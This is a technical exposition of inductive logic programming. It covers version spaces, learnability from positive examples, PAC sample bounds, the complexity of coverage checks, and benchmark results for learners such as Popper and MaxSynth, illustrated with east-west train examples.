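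In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) introduced the term "version space" for the set of rules that fit all the labels. Mitchell's method removes candidates as labels arrive and never has to backtrack. The paper discusses the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. The ordering lets us store the version space by keeping only its most general and most specific members. Any clause between "a closed car" and the lgg must cover both positives, since it is at least as general as the lgg. It must also exclude t3, since otherwise "a closed car" would cover t3 too.

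Mitchell's procedure uses whatever labels it is given, while Shapiro's system can ask its user for labels. They otherwise have much in common, and De Raedt and Bruynooghe describe a generic learning algorithm, Gencol, that becomes either one with suitable settings.

The agreement among the surviving rules depends entirely on the language bias. If any set of make-ups could be a rule, there would be 16,384 possible rules, and 2,048 of them would fit the three labels. Exactly half of those 2,048 rules would cover any given unlabelled make-up, so the labels would give us no information about any other train.

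### What kinds of question can help

Questions such as "is t5 eastbound?" are membership queries. Each answer gives one bit of information, so choosing among three surviving rules can take two queries, and choosing among the 7,828,354 rules for a car with six properties would take at least 23.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares membership queries with several stronger kinds. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole rule and is told whether it is correct, with a counterexample if it isn't. In the trains example, one equivalence query replaces two membership queries. We propose "a short car and a closed car, possibly the same one". If the counterexample is a westbound train that this rule covers, only "a car both short and closed" can be right. If it is an eastbound train that the rule misses, only "a closed car" can be right. Angluin describes a general version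 of this strategy, in which the learner proposes a rule that covers exactly the examples covered by a majority of the surviving rules, so each counterexample removes at least half of them.

Another kind, the subset query, asks whether everything a rule covers is positive, and so whether the rule is over-general. Angluin illustrates the queries with poker, where the concept to learn is "the first hand beats the second". One possible rule is "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". A pair of twos against a pair of jacks fits that rule but loses, so it is a counterexample that could be given in reply to a subset query. But only someone who already knows the concept can answer such a query. With a finite set of labels, we can find counterexamples among the labelled cases but can't rule out others.

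Membership queries are easier for a person to answer, but they have problems of their own. In Angluin's example, a program that learns to recognise tumours has to generate a realistic X-ray for each query. The learner may also need a huge number of queries. Angluin proved that if a rule may require any combination of n yes-or-no attributes, learning it can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries, which is over a billion for 30 attributes. This holds even if the learner can also use subset queries and equivalence queries without counterexamples. The hard part is finding the first positive case. After that, 30 membership queries are enough, because the learner can change each attribute in turn and keep those that affect the label. This is the method that Sammut traced to Bruner, Goodnow and Austin.

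### When the lgg covers a negative

If t5 is eastbound and t4 is not, none of the six rules fits. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of an online textbook, warns that a version space can easily become empty in this way. We could find this out by eliminating rules one at a time, but checking the lgg alone is enough.

Idestam-Almquist states the principle behind the check in *Generalization of Clauses under Implication*. If any generalisation of the positives is consistent with the negatives, then their least general generalisation (lgg) is consistent too. Suppose that some clause C covers every positive and no negative. C must be at least as general as the lgg, so it covers everything the lgg covers. The lgg therefore covers no negatives either. If the lgg does cover a negative, then no single clause in the language can separate the positives from the negatives.

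The lgg of the three positives t1, t2 and t5 is "a closed car", because t5 has no short car. Train t4 also has a closed car, but it is westbound. This proves that no single clause can cover all three positives without also covering t4.

The two possible remedies are more clauses and a richer language. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf note that a learner can split the positives into groups and take a separate lgg for each group. We can test whether this could work by applying the same check to each positive on its own. The most specific description of t5 is "a car both long and closed", and t4 has such a car. Every clause that covers t5 therefore also covers t4, so adding clauses cannot separate them.

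Unless a label is wrong, the language lacks a predicate that the learner needs. Here, the rule "eastbound if no car is both short and open" fits all five trains, but our clauses cannot express it because they can only require a train to have a certain kind of car, not to lack one. The failed check identifies which pair of trains the new predicate has to tell apart.

More clauses would be enough if t4 and t5 were replaced by t6, an eastbound train with one long open car. The lgg of t1, t2 and t6 is "a car", which covers t3. But t6's own description, "a car both long and open", doesn't cover t3. Two clauses would then fit all the examples, one for a short closed car and one for a long open car.

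Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. Theory X has two clauses, but if every eastbound train in the sample has a short closed car, the lgg will pass and the missing second clause will go unnoticed. The lgg may also exceed the learner's limit on clause length, in which case the learner can't return it, and a shorter clause that fits may not exist.

The check can also fail when it shouldn't, if the rules are recursive. Idestam-Almquist gives two examples to generalise:

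```
number(s(0))       :- number(0).
number(s(s(s(0)))) :- number(s(0)).
```

Their lgg under theta-subsumption is `number(s(X)) :- number(Y)`, which means that if at least one thing is a number, then the successor of everything is a number. Suppose a box is not a number and "the successor of a box is a number" is a negative example. Given that 0 is a number, the lgg covers this negative example. The ordinary rule `number(s(X)) :- number(X)` implies both examples without covering the negative one. As with the nat clauses earlier, the rule does not theta-subsume the second example, so our proof does not apply to the rule.

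### What positive examples alone can establish

If we remove t3, nothing contradicts any of the six rules, even the one that makes every train eastbound. The ordering still ranks the rules, but a rule's rank is not a reason to reject it.

If the labels are correct and the true rule is a single non-recursive clause in the language, then the true rule is at least as general as the lgg, so every train that the lgg covers is eastbound. The lgg may still be too narrow, because any of the five rules above it could be the true one. We would therefore be wrong to call "a short car" an over-generalisation merely because a narrower rule fits the same trains.

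We also can't improve a rule just by making it narrower. If we could, the best rule would be a list of the positive examples. Cropper and Morel similarly point out that an ILP system can very easily produce an overly specific solution by building a bottom clause for each example.

A learner might do better with an endless supply of positive examples. E. Mark Gold studied this problem in 1967 for formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, and a rule about trains similarly picks out a set of trains. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the work that followed. In Gold's model, the learner receives positive examples one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every positive example eventually appears. The learner makes a guess after each example, and it succeeds if it eventually reaches a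 correct guess that it never changes.

Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a class in the limit from positive examples alone if the class contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. The same problem arises in a simpler class of rules about trains, where a train can have any number of cars. The candidate rules are "at most one car", "at most two cars" and so on, along with "every train".

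Suppose some learner can learn "every train" and every rule of the form "at most n cars" from positive examples alone. We give it example trains until it guesses "every train", by which time the longest train so far has, say, 12 cars. From then on we give it only trains with at most 12 cars. If it keeps its guess, it fails if the true rule is "at most 12 cars". If it changes to "at most 12 cars", we give it a train with 13 cars and continue until it guesses "every train" again. By repeating this, and making sure that every train appears at some point, we can make the learner keep changing its guess forever, so it fails to learn "every train". Negative examples remove the difficulty. The learner can guess "every train" until it gets a negative example, and then set the limit one car below the shortest negative example so far.

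Dana Angluin later showed that a class of languages is learnable from positive examples alone exactly when each language has a tell-tale and the learner has a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale. A tell-tale is a finite set of the language's members that no narrower language in the class fully contains. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can adopt that language without the risk that a narrower one is correct.

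Of the two trains we asked about earlier, t5 is a tell-tale for "a closed car", because neither of the narrower rules covers it. Train t4 is a tell-tale for "a short car and a closed car, possibly the same one". The rule "every train" has no tell-tale in Gold's problem, because any finite collection of trains also fits "at most n cars" for some n.

A finite class always has tell-tales, since each rule needs at most one distinguishing train for every narrower rule. Gold's result therefore doesn't apply, at least in principle, to a learner that limits both the length and the number of its clauses. The limit on number matters more than one might expect. Lange and colleagues consider a class made up of every language that contains a single string, plus the language that contains all strings. Positive examples are enough to learn unions of up to k of these languages, for any fixed k. Without a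 limit on k, learning becomes impossible, because the unions then include every finite language as well as the language of all strings. The ILP equivalent is a learner that may cover all cases with one clause or add a separate clause for each example, without limit.

None of this helps a learner notice that it has already over-generalised. As Lange and colleagues put it, "an overgeneralized hypothesis cannot be detected from text", where "text" is Gold's term for a sequence of positives. If the learner's rule covers everything the true rule covers and more, every later positive will fit it. The obvious precaution is to choose the narrowest rule that fits and to change it only when a new positive falls outside it. Learners that change their rule only then are called conservative, and a conservative learner that succeeds on a class never over-generalises on it.

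However, Lange and Zeugmann constructed a class that some learner can learn from positive examples but no conservative learner can. Some of its languages contain more or fewer strings depending on how long a particular program runs, and a conservative learner for the class would solve the halting problem, which no program can solve. So for some classes, a successful learner has to risk guesses that are too broad. Even then, there is generally no way to determine whether its current guess is final.

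### How many random examples are enough

In Gold's model, a learner succeeds if it is eventually right. If the examples are random, we can instead ask how wrong a rule is likely to be after a fixed number of them. Leslie Valiant introduced this standard in 1984, and it later became known as "probably approximately correct" learning. A rule's error rate is the share of random cases it classifies wrongly, either by covering a negative or by missing a positive. Let H be a finite class of candidate rules, ε the error rate we can tolerate and δ the risk we accept of exceeding it.

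A rule with an error rate above ε classifies one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. The probability that it classifies m independent examples correctly is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). This is no greater than δ if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

For an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the formula gives these numbers:

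| Rules in the class | Random examples needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 |
| 6 | 48 |
| 1 million | 169 |
| 10¹⁶ | 399 |

The largest class in the table is about the size of a rule space that Cropper and Morel searched with Popper. The number of examples needed grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* considers a class of rules over 30 yes-or-no attributes, where a rule may require each attribute to be true, require it to be false or ignore it. It calculates that 752 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 5% with 99% confidence.

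The logarithm doesn't keep the number of examples small if we allow arbitrary lists of positives. The *V-LoL* images can show up to 1.6 billion different four-car trains, so there are 2 to the power of 1.6 billion possible lists. The formula then requires about 11 billion examples, several times the number of trains.

The result holds only if the examples are independent random draws from the same population as the future cases, their labels are correct, and the class is fixed before anyone looks at the data. If a user tries one language bias, finds no rule that fits and then adds predicates until one does, |H| has to count every rule the user would have been willing to try. The result also concerns only the average error over the population. If trains with a closed car and no short car make up 3% of traffic, the rule "a closed car" could be wrong about every one of them and still have an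 error rate of only 3%.

Five random examples guarantee almost nothing about a rule's accuracy. A rule that is wrong about 10% of trains has a 59% chance of fitting all five. Even with only six candidate rules, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that a rule that fits has an error rate below about 62%, and that limit is worse than the 50% error rate expected from tossing a coin. With a million candidates, the limit rises to about 97%. These are worst-case figures, and a rule learned from five examples may well be accurate, but that is too few examples to show it.

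The labels of five well-chosen examples, t1 to t5, identify the true rule exactly, but only if it is one of the six on the list. A random sample can test a rule without such a list. Angluin suggests using random examples in place of equivalence queries when no expert can answer the queries.

If over-generalisation is the main worry, it makes sense to sample at random only from the cases the rule covers. This is practical for anyone who can get labels on request, for example by querying a neural network. If more than 10% of the covered cases were negative, the chance that 30 random ones would all be positive would be at most about 4%. The test doesn't use the ordering, and it works equally well for a rule that someone guessed.

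## How hard it is to check what a rule covers: complexity results and running times

Eliminating candidate rules, testing an lgg against a negative and sampling the cases a rule covers all require checking whether a rule covers a given example. We can do this by eye for three trains, but for a long rule about a molecule or a large database, a computer may take too long to be practical. If it stops early, an over-general rule can look safe.

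### Matching against facts and searching for a proof

Suppose the background knowledge is just a list of facts, and the body of the rule doesn't mention the predicate in its head. We can then write the example and all the facts as one clause without variables:

```
east(t3) :- has_car(t1,c1), short(c1), closed(c1),
            has_car(t2,c2), short(c2), closed(c2),
            has_car(t2,c3), long(c3), open(c3),
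            has_car(t3,c4), short(c4), open(c4).
```

A rule covers t3 exactly when it theta-subsumes this clause. The rule "a short car" does so with the substitution that replaces X with t3 and Y with c4.

In database terms, the rule's body is a conjunctive query, which looks for rows that jointly meet a list of conditions. *Learning Over Dirty Data Without Cleaning* (Picado, Davis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rule that a film is high-grossing if it is a comedy released in May. To check whether the rule covers *Star Wars*, a program looks for an identifier that connects this title to the genre "comedy" and the month "May". Identifier 10 does so in the paper's toy database, so the rule covers the film.

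If the background knowledge also contains general rules, such as "any car with a roof is closed", we can first derive every fact that follows from them, then match as before. This always works in Datalog, a restricted form of Prolog without nested data structures, because only finitely many facts can follow. Cropper and Dumančić say that Datalog trades expressive power for efficiency and decidability.

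Checking whether a recursive rule covers an example can take several steps. *Preprocessing in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hunter, 2021) includes a learned program with a clause stating that a word is a palindrome if its first and last letters match and its middle is a palindrome. Other clauses cover words of one letter or none. To prove that the program covers "racecar", a computer has to apply the recursive clause to "racecar", "aceca" and "cec", and then the one-letter clause to "e". In full Prolog, such a search may never end, and no program can tell in every case whether a search will end.

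### Graph colouring as a coverage check

Lewis Baxter proved in 1977 that even plain matching against facts is NP-complete. We can see why by translating a puzzle into a coverage check. The puzzle is to give each point of a graph one of three colours so that no two points joined by a line share a colour.

```
P --- Q
| \   |
|   \ |
S --- R
```

Each point becomes a variable and each line becomes a condition. The background knowledge lists the six ordered pairs of different colours.

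```
ok :- differ(P,Q), differ(Q,R), differ(R,S), differ(S,P), differ(P,R).

differ(red,green).    differ(green,red).
differ(red,blue).     differ(blue,red).
differ(green,blue).   differ(blue,green).
```

The rule covers the example "ok" exactly when the graph has a valid colouring, because a substitution that turns every condition into a fact is a valid colouring. One solution makes P red, R blue, and both Q and S green. Of the 3⁴ = 81 possible substitutions, six work. Adding a line between Q and S adds the condition differ(Q,S). None of the 81 substitutions then works, because the four points need four different colours and only three are available.

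The same translation works for any graph, so a method that was fast on every coverage check would also be fast on every three-colouring puzzle. Three-colouring is NP-complete, so the method would also give fast solutions to a huge range of other problems, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The background knowledge has only six facts however large the graph is, so the difficulty comes entirely from the length of the rule.

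The number of substitutions grows very quickly with the number of variables. A rule with ten body variables and twenty possible constants for each has 20¹⁰ substitutions, or about 10¹³. A computer that tried a million every second would need almost four months to try them all.

### What an unfinished search can hide

A substitution that proves coverage can be verified quickly by looking up each condition once among the facts, although finding the substitution may take a long time. So once someone has shown that a rule covers a negative example, anyone else can quickly check this evidence that the rule is over-general. In one of Hunter's examples, a candidate rule classifies a word as a palindrome if its middle is empty. The word "at" is a negative example with an empty middle, so it contradicts the rule.

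Showing that a rule does not cover an example is coNP-complete. We have to exclude every substitution, and nobody knows a general way to condense that work into a short, checkable proof. Some cases do have short proofs, such as the four points that all need different colours.

This asymmetry matters if a program records "not covered" when it runs out of time. If the example is negative, the program may miss that the rule wrongly covers it, making the rule look narrower than it is. If the example is positive, the rule may wrongly look incomplete. A system like Popper, which responds to an incomplete rule by discarding all more specific rules, could then discard the correct one. Recording such cases as undecided would be safer. An auditor can conclude that a rule covers no known negative example only if the search finished for all of them.

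A similar error can occur without any time limit. Hunter extended Popper with a step that compares candidate programs with the bottom clause of each example before the search begins. The step uses theta-subsumption because implication between clauses is undecidable. If a candidate theta-subsumes the bottom clause of a negative example, it covers that example and can safely be discarded. If a candidate fails to theta-subsume the bottom clause of a positive example, it may still cover the example through recursion. Hunter proved that discarding such candidates can lose correct programs, but found that this was not a significant limitation on many problems. On train problems, the extra step cut learning times more than tenfold on average.

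### Why short rules stay cheap

For a fixed rule, the time needed for a check grows polynomially with the amount of data. A rule with k body variables has at most nᵏ substitutions over n constants, and each takes one look-up per condition. Doubling the number of constants multiplies this limit by four if the rule has two body variables, and by 1,024 if it has ten. A rule short enough for a person to read is therefore usually quick to check.

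Programs also try far fewer substitutions than this limit, because they fill in one variable at a time and drop a partial substitution as soon as a condition fails. For example, the rule "a short car and a closed car, possibly the same one" has two body variables, and the facts mention seven constants, so there are 49 possible substitutions. Train t2 has only two cars, so only four of these substitutions assign both variables to cars in t2.

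A learner has to do more checking than an auditor with one finished rule. If it considers 10,000 candidates and has 200 examples, it may need two million checks, and a few slow ones can dominate the running time. Learners that work upwards from the examples also have to check very long clauses. The relative lgg of t1 and t2 had 34 conditions before reduction, and finding the redundant ones takes further subsumption checks. Testing the lgg against the negatives can prove that no single clause fits the examples, but the lgg may be the slowest clause to check.

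### Where random problems become hard

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so we can't infer from it how often a learner will meet a hard check. Giordana and Saitta (2000) studied this in *Phase Transitions in Relational Learning*, using randomly generated rules and examples. They found that a small change in the size of a rule or an example can reduce the probability that the rule covers the example from almost one to almost zero. They called this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

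We can estimate where it happens for the kind of problem researchers later used to test learners. Each rule has four variables, and each condition uses a different two-place predicate. Each example has 100 facts per predicate. With twenty constants there are 400 ordered pairs, so any one condition holds for a quarter of them. A given substitution satisfies all m conditions with probability (1/4)ᵐ. There are 20⁴ = 160,000 substitutions, so on average 160,000 / 4ᵐ of them succeed.

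| Conditions in the rule | Average number of successful substitutions |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 156 |
| 7 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.01 |

A rule with five conditions covers almost every random example here, while a rule with twelve covers at most one in a hundred. With forty constants, only a sixteenth of the pairs satisfy each condition, so adding a sixth condition cuts the average number of ways to satisfy the rule from 2.4 to 0.15. This makes it hard to judge a rule by reading it, because whether five seemingly demanding conditions exclude anything depends on how many facts each example contains.

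The checks are slowest near the transition. If a rule has few conditions, many substitutions succeed and the search soon finds one, while if it has many conditions, most attempts fail early. In between, many partial substitutions satisfy nearly all the conditions before they fail. *Phase transitions and relational learning* (Saitta, Giordana and Cornuéjols, 2012) reports that this peak occurs at problem sizes typical in relational learning, and that smart search algorithms only partly reduce it.

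In *Relational Learning as Search in a Critical Region* (2003), Botta, Giordana and colleagues tested FOIL and other learners on 451 artificial problems of this kind. The hidden rules had between 5 and about 30 conditions, the examples had between 12 and about 40 constants, and each training set contained 100 positives and 100 negatives. Wherever the hidden rule lay, the learners produced rules in or near the transition. In one region of problems, all the learners failed, producing rules that predicted no better than random guessing. FOIL failed when the hidden rule lay in the transition, and also beyond it if there were few constants. Longer hidden rules were sometimes easier to learn than shorter ones.

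One explanation is that a learner that starts from a general rule has nothing to guide its first choices. Until its rule reaches the transition, adding any condition leaves nearly all the positives and negatives covered, so the candidates have almost the same score. *On the connection between the phase transition of the covering test* (Alphonse and Osmani, 2007) illustrates such a plateau with a much smaller problem. Each example has three attributes with values 0 or 1, and it is positive if exactly one of the last two is 1. Each of the six possible single-condition rules covers two positives and two negatives, so they all have the same score.

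Botta and colleagues saw the phase transition as a problem for learning algorithms in general. Alphonse and Osmani disagree because all the learners in those experiments generated new conditions without using the examples, which served only to score the results. Their alternative learner, Propal, compares a positive example with a negative one and considers only conditions that exclude the negative. In the small problem, the positive 001 and the negative 000 differ only in the last attribute, so the rule must require that attribute to be 1. The negative 011 then forces the middle attribute to be 0. Propal therefore finds a correct rule for this positive without any search.

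Alphonse and Osmani added near misses, which are negative examples that differ from a positive one in only one respect, to the artificial problems. Propal could then cross any plateau and reach the hidden rule, but the near misses did not help FOIL. So the failures depended on the choice of examples and how the learners used them, as well as on the hidden rules. Near misses are hard to find in a fixed dataset, but the queries of Bruner, Goodnow and Austin, which change one thing at a time, can produce them.

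### Faster engines

Checking whether a rule covers an example is a constraint satisfaction problem, in which, as in a sudoku, the values chosen must meet all the constraints at once. *Fast Theta-Subsumption with Constraint Satisfaction Algorithms* (Maloberti and Sebag, 2004) presents Django, an engine that does the check with methods for solving such problems. The best method depends on where the check lies relative to the phase transition, so Maloberti and Sebag added a layer called Meta-Django that chooses one for each check. The speed-up ranged from 2.5 to 30 times on data about molecules that cause mutations, and was larger on their artificial problems, which were bigger.

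Another approach turns the check into a search for a clique, a set of points in a graph that are all joined to one another. Each point represents a match between one condition and one fact, and a line joins two points if they match different conditions and give their shared variables the same values. For the rule "a car both short and closed" and train t2, has_car(X,Y) can match with Y as c2 or c3, while short(Y) and closed(Y) can each match only with Y as c2. The three matches that use c2 form a clique with one point for each condition, which proves that the rule covers t2. *Efficient theta-subsumption based on graph algorithms* reports that pruning methods from an existing clique algorithm dramatically reduced the search.

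Running times vary widely even between similar checks. Kuželka and Železný found in *A Restarted Strategy for Efficient Subsumption Testing* that the distribution of running times developed a heavier tail as problems moved through the phase transition, so very long runs became more common. Because a bad early choice can trap a search for a long time, their engine, Resumer2, restarts the search at random points. Restarting alone could make it impossible to prove that a rule does not cover an example, since no run might ever try every substitution. However, Resumer2 always reaches a correct answer in finite time, whether or not the rule covers the example. An auditor needs that guarantee to trust an answer of "not covered".

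Many ILP systems rely on Prolog's built-in proof search, which tries a rule's conditions from left to right. *Efficient Learning and Evaluation of Complex Concepts in Inductive Logic Programming* (2010) found this inadequate for the long clauses that ProGolem, a bottom-up learner, must check. *Subsumer* (Santos and Muggleton, 2010) describes a dedicated subsumption engine written in Prolog. With an engine of this kind, ProGolem learned rules about how proteins bind certain sugars, and these rules predicted binding significantly better than those of other learners.

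Theorem provers use subsumption to discard redundant clauses, and a single proof search can involve millions of checks. More recent work on the theorem prover Vampire uses a SAT solver for these checks, which is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of constraints. Each true-or-false value represents whether two literals are matched, and the constraints rule out combinations of matches that assign different terms to the same variable in a clause. Provers generally use a slightly stricter test than ILP does, because they don't let two literals in one clause match the same literal in the other, so their speed doesn't carry over directly to coverage checks.

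### Restrictions that make checks easier

A learner can also avoid hard checks by excluding the rules that cause them. Golem's determinate clauses need no search because they leave at most one value to try for each body variable, but our rules about trains are not determinate. Herbrich describes a wider class of clauses that algorithms can still check quickly by first selecting suitable matches. For example, has_car(t2,Y) leaves two choices for Y, but only one of those cars is short, so we can avoid the choice by starting with short(Y).

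Checking a rule is also easier when its body variables fall into two groups and no condition contains variables from both, because we can then check each group separately. Splitting ten variables into two groups of five reduces 20¹⁰ substitutions to 2 × 20⁵, or 6.4 million. Giordana and Saitta's random rules link all their variables, so they can't be split this way.

Even linked variables can be easy to handle. Suppose ten variables form a chain, with one condition between each variable and the next. We first record which values of the ninth variable allow some value of the tenth. We then record which values of the eighth allow one of the recorded values of the ninth, and so on back to the first. Each of the nine conditions takes at most 400 look-ups, so the whole check takes at most 3,600.

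Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A rule's graph has a line between any two variables that share a condition. A chain of variables has treewidth 1, a ring has 2, and a group of k variables that are all linked to one another has k − 1. For rules of treewidth w, the time for a check grows roughly as n to the power of w + 1, so a limit on treewidth keeps checks polynomial even for rules with many variables. The limit excludes rules that relate many things to one another, such as "five cars, no two of the same colour", which has treewidth 4. It doesn't affect the earlier rules about short and closed cars, because the head already fixes the train and no condition links one car to another.

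Some ILP systems adopt object identity, a convention under which different variables must stand for different things. This simplifies the ordering, since two variables can no longer make a condition redundant by standing for the same car. It also reduces the number of substitutions for ten variables and twenty constants from about 10¹³ to 6.7 × 10¹¹. But object identity on its own does not make checking tractable, and it can make an easy check hard. For example, if a chain has as many variables as there are constants, its variables must match every constant exactly once. Finding such a match is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete.

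Object identity also changes what a rule covers. The rule with the conditions has_car(X,Y), short(Y), has_car(X,Z), closed(Z) then requires two different cars, so it no longer covers t1, whose only car is both short and closed. An auditor who doesn't know which convention the learner used could therefore be wrong about the rule's coverage.

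## Benchmark experiments with learning programs given few examples

Since coverage checks take time, a learner saves work if it can draw more than one conclusion from each of them. Popper does this by repeating three steps:

1. Generate. A constraint solver proposes a program that satisfies all the constraints so far, starting with the smallest programs.
2. Test. Prolog runs the program on the labelled examples. If it covers every positive and no negative, Popper returns it and stops.
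3. Constrain. If the program covers a negative, Popper rules out its generalisations. If it misses a positive, Popper rules out its specialisations. Popper then goes back to step 1.

If a program covers no positive examples, Popper also rules out every larger non-recursive program that contains it, because the smaller program would contribute nothing. Cropper and Morel proved that these constraints never remove a smallest correct program. Popper therefore returns a smallest correct program if the user's language contains a correct one and every candidate eventually stops running.

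Because Popper tries small programs first, pruning is more useful when a clause misses a positive example than when it covers a negative one. A clause that misses a positive rules out all its longer versions, which Popper hasn't tried yet. A clause that covers a negative rules out more general programs, but more general single clauses are usually shorter, so Popper has already tried most of them. This constraint therefore mainly removes larger programs that contain the clause alongside others.

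### What the pruning saves

Cropper and Morel compared Popper with a brute-force version that rules out only the program it has just tested. In their first experiment, a player wins a game by pressing certain buttons, and the learner has to work out which. There were 200 positive and 200 negative examples, including near misses in which the player pressed all but one of the right buttons. Within a minute, the brute-force version could learn a rule with three buttons when there were 20 to choose from, but only one when there were 200. Popper learned rules with ten buttons in both cases.

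There are more than 10¹⁶ ways to choose up to ten buttons from 200. But a rule that requires a wrong button will normally miss at least one positive example, and Popper then discards every longer rule that requires that button. After 200 tests of one-button rules, only the ten right buttons should be left, and these can form only 1,023 rules.

The other experiments used far fewer examples. In one, a robot had to reach the top row of a grid from any starting position, and the learner got 20 positive and 20 negative examples. Popper was about 40 times faster than brute force on average and made the most accurate predictions. In another, the learners had to find ten programs about lists, most of them recursive, from ten positives and ten negatives each. The table shows five of these tasks, with accuracy on 2,000 new lists. Guessing would achieve 50% accuracy, and the time limit was 300 seconds.

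| Task | Popper | Brute force | Aleph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the first k elements | 100% in 0.8 s | 50% in 300 s | 50% |
| Are all elements even? | 100% in 4 s | 100% in 159 s | 50% |
| Find the last element | 100% in 2 s | 50% in 300 s | 50% |
| Is the list sorted? | 100% in 23 s | 50% in 300 s | 68% |
| Are the first three elements the same? | 99% in 0.2 s | 99% in 0.4 s | 99% |

Brute force failed on six of the ten tasks, while Popper reached at least 98% on all of them. Aleph did well on only two, neither of which needs recursion.

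The rule Popper learned in the last row of the table may be over-general. The elements were random numbers from 1 to 100, so if the negatives were random lists, only about one in a hundred would have matching first and second elements. The shorter rule "the first two elements are the same" would then usually fit all ten negatives, and Popper returns the shortest rule that fits. That rule would be wrong about nearly every list with exactly two matching elements at the start, but it would still score about 99.5% on the test. Learning it would also explain why Popper finished this task faster than any other, although the correct rule is one of the longer ones.

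Pruning doesn't remove the need for a small vocabulary. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses Popper to learn a description of a task from demonstrations. It learns one predicate at a time and adds each result to the background knowledge, because learning a single program for the whole task would make the search too large. The user still chooses the predicates and their order. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses Popper more narrowly, to learn a table of how relations combine. An entry might state that a mother's brother is an uncle. Another program then uses the table to check a language model's reasoning, so one wrong entry could cause the same mistake many times.

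### Scoring a rule by how much it covers

Without negative examples, nothing contradicts the broadest rule, and a search for the shortest program will find it first. *Inductive First-Order Formula Synthesis by ASP* (2026) presents the learner FORCE, which is given only positive examples and looks for properties they all share. The formula "true" would always fit, so FORCE instead combines the most specific formulas that fit all the examples. This is close to Plotkin's preference for the least general hypothesis.

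Muggleton (1996), in *Learning from Positive Data*, proposed a compromise based on probability. Suppose the positives are random draws from the cases that the true rule covers. If a rule covers a fraction g of all cases, each case it covers is 1/g times as likely to turn up among the positives as in the whole population. For a rule that covers all m positives,

probability of the rule given the examples ∝ prior probability × (1/g)^m.

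A rule's prior probability is how likely it was before anyone saw the examples, and longer rules normally get lower priors. Suppose one rule covers half of all cases and another covers a tenth, all within the first rule's half. If the broader rule were true, each random positive would have a one in five chance of falling in that tenth, so three positives that all fall there favour the narrower rule by a factor of (0.5/0.1)³ = 125.

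We can apply this to the trains if we assume that all fourteen make-ups are equally common. "A closed car" covers nine of them and "a car both short and closed" covers five, so each positive example that fits both rules favours the narrower one by a factor of 1.8. Suppose the extra condition makes the narrower rule four times less likely before we see any examples. After two positives, the combined factor is only 3.2, so the broader rule is still more likely. A third positive with a short closed car raises the factor to 5.8, which makes the narrower rule more likely. We can use theta-subsumption to determine which rule is more general, but not when to switch between them.

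Muggleton requires a low expected error instead of exact identification, so his result is consistent with Gold's theorem. He proves that the expected error is at most (2.33 + 2 ln m)/m after m positive examples, compared with (1.51 + 2 ln m)/m for a mixture of positive and negative examples.

| Random examples | Error bound, positives only | Error bound, both kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | over 100% | 95% |
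| 20 | 42% | 38% |
| 100 | 12% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Negative examples hardly improve the guarantee, and neither bound is useful with five examples. The theorem assumes the true rule covers at most half of all cases, so a rule that covers nothing already has an error of at most 50%.

Muggleton built this score into a version of Progol, which estimates g by generating random cases and counting how many the rule covers. The tests used between 5 and 1,280 examples and three kinds of problem: classifying animals, recognising illegal chess positions and learning a small English grammar. Progol needed fewer examples when learning from positives only than from a mixture of positives and negatives for the animals and the grammar, but more for chess. On the animals, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of examples grew. Muggleton traced this to swings in the number of negatives covered.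 More examples let the learner accept longer programs, and a longer program can be more general because it may have more clauses.

The score depends on two strong assumptions: that the learner knows how likely each rule was beforehand, and that it can estimate how common each kind of case is, so that it can tell what random positives would look like. Muggleton found the first more worrying. An auditor who chooses which inputs to send to a neural network could easily get the second wrong. If the auditor queries only trains with a short car, every positive will have a short car whatever the network does, and the formula would wrongly treat this as evidence for a narrower rule.

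### When some labels are wrong

Popper's constraints assume that every label is correct. In *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures*, Wahlig (2021) relaxed them so that one mislabelled example could no longer remove the best rule. The modified system handled noise better but ran more slowly.

Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, introduced a successor called MaxSynth. It gives every program a cost and looks for the cheapest one:

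cost = number of literals + positives missed + negatives covered.

MaxSynth looks for the program with the lowest total of literals and misclassified examples. The empty program covers nothing, so its total is the number of positives, which gives MaxSynth a safe way to prune. Suppose there are 20 positives and a rule covers six negatives. Every generalisation of the rule also covers those six, so one with 14 or more literals has a total of at least 20 and can't beat the empty program. MaxSynth discards these long generalisations but keeps the shorter ones, since the six negatives might be mislabelled. On one game with 10% of the labels changed at random, this type of pruning reduced the search from 21,025 programs to 136.

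MaxSynth was significantly more accurate than Popper on 25 of 42 tasks and significantly less accurate on four. When Hocquette and colleagues changed 30% of the labels in a rock-paper-scissors task, MaxSynth stayed above 90% accuracy, while Popper and Aleph fell below 55%.

The same tolerance can make MaxSynth ignore correct labels. In one game without noise, the correct program had 11 literals. MaxSynth instead chose a five-literal program that missed two positive examples, because its literals and errors totalled only seven. That program reached 75% accuracy on new examples, while Popper reached 100%.

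MaxSynth's cost function also has no term like Muggleton's g. Without negatives, "a car" has a cost of two and "a closed car" has a cost of three, however many eastbound trains with closed cars we add. Adding one westbound train without a closed car makes the two rules tie, and adding a second gives "a closed car" the lower cost. With just t1, t2 and t3, the empty program has the lowest cost, because missing two positives adds less to the cost than any rule that separates them from t3.

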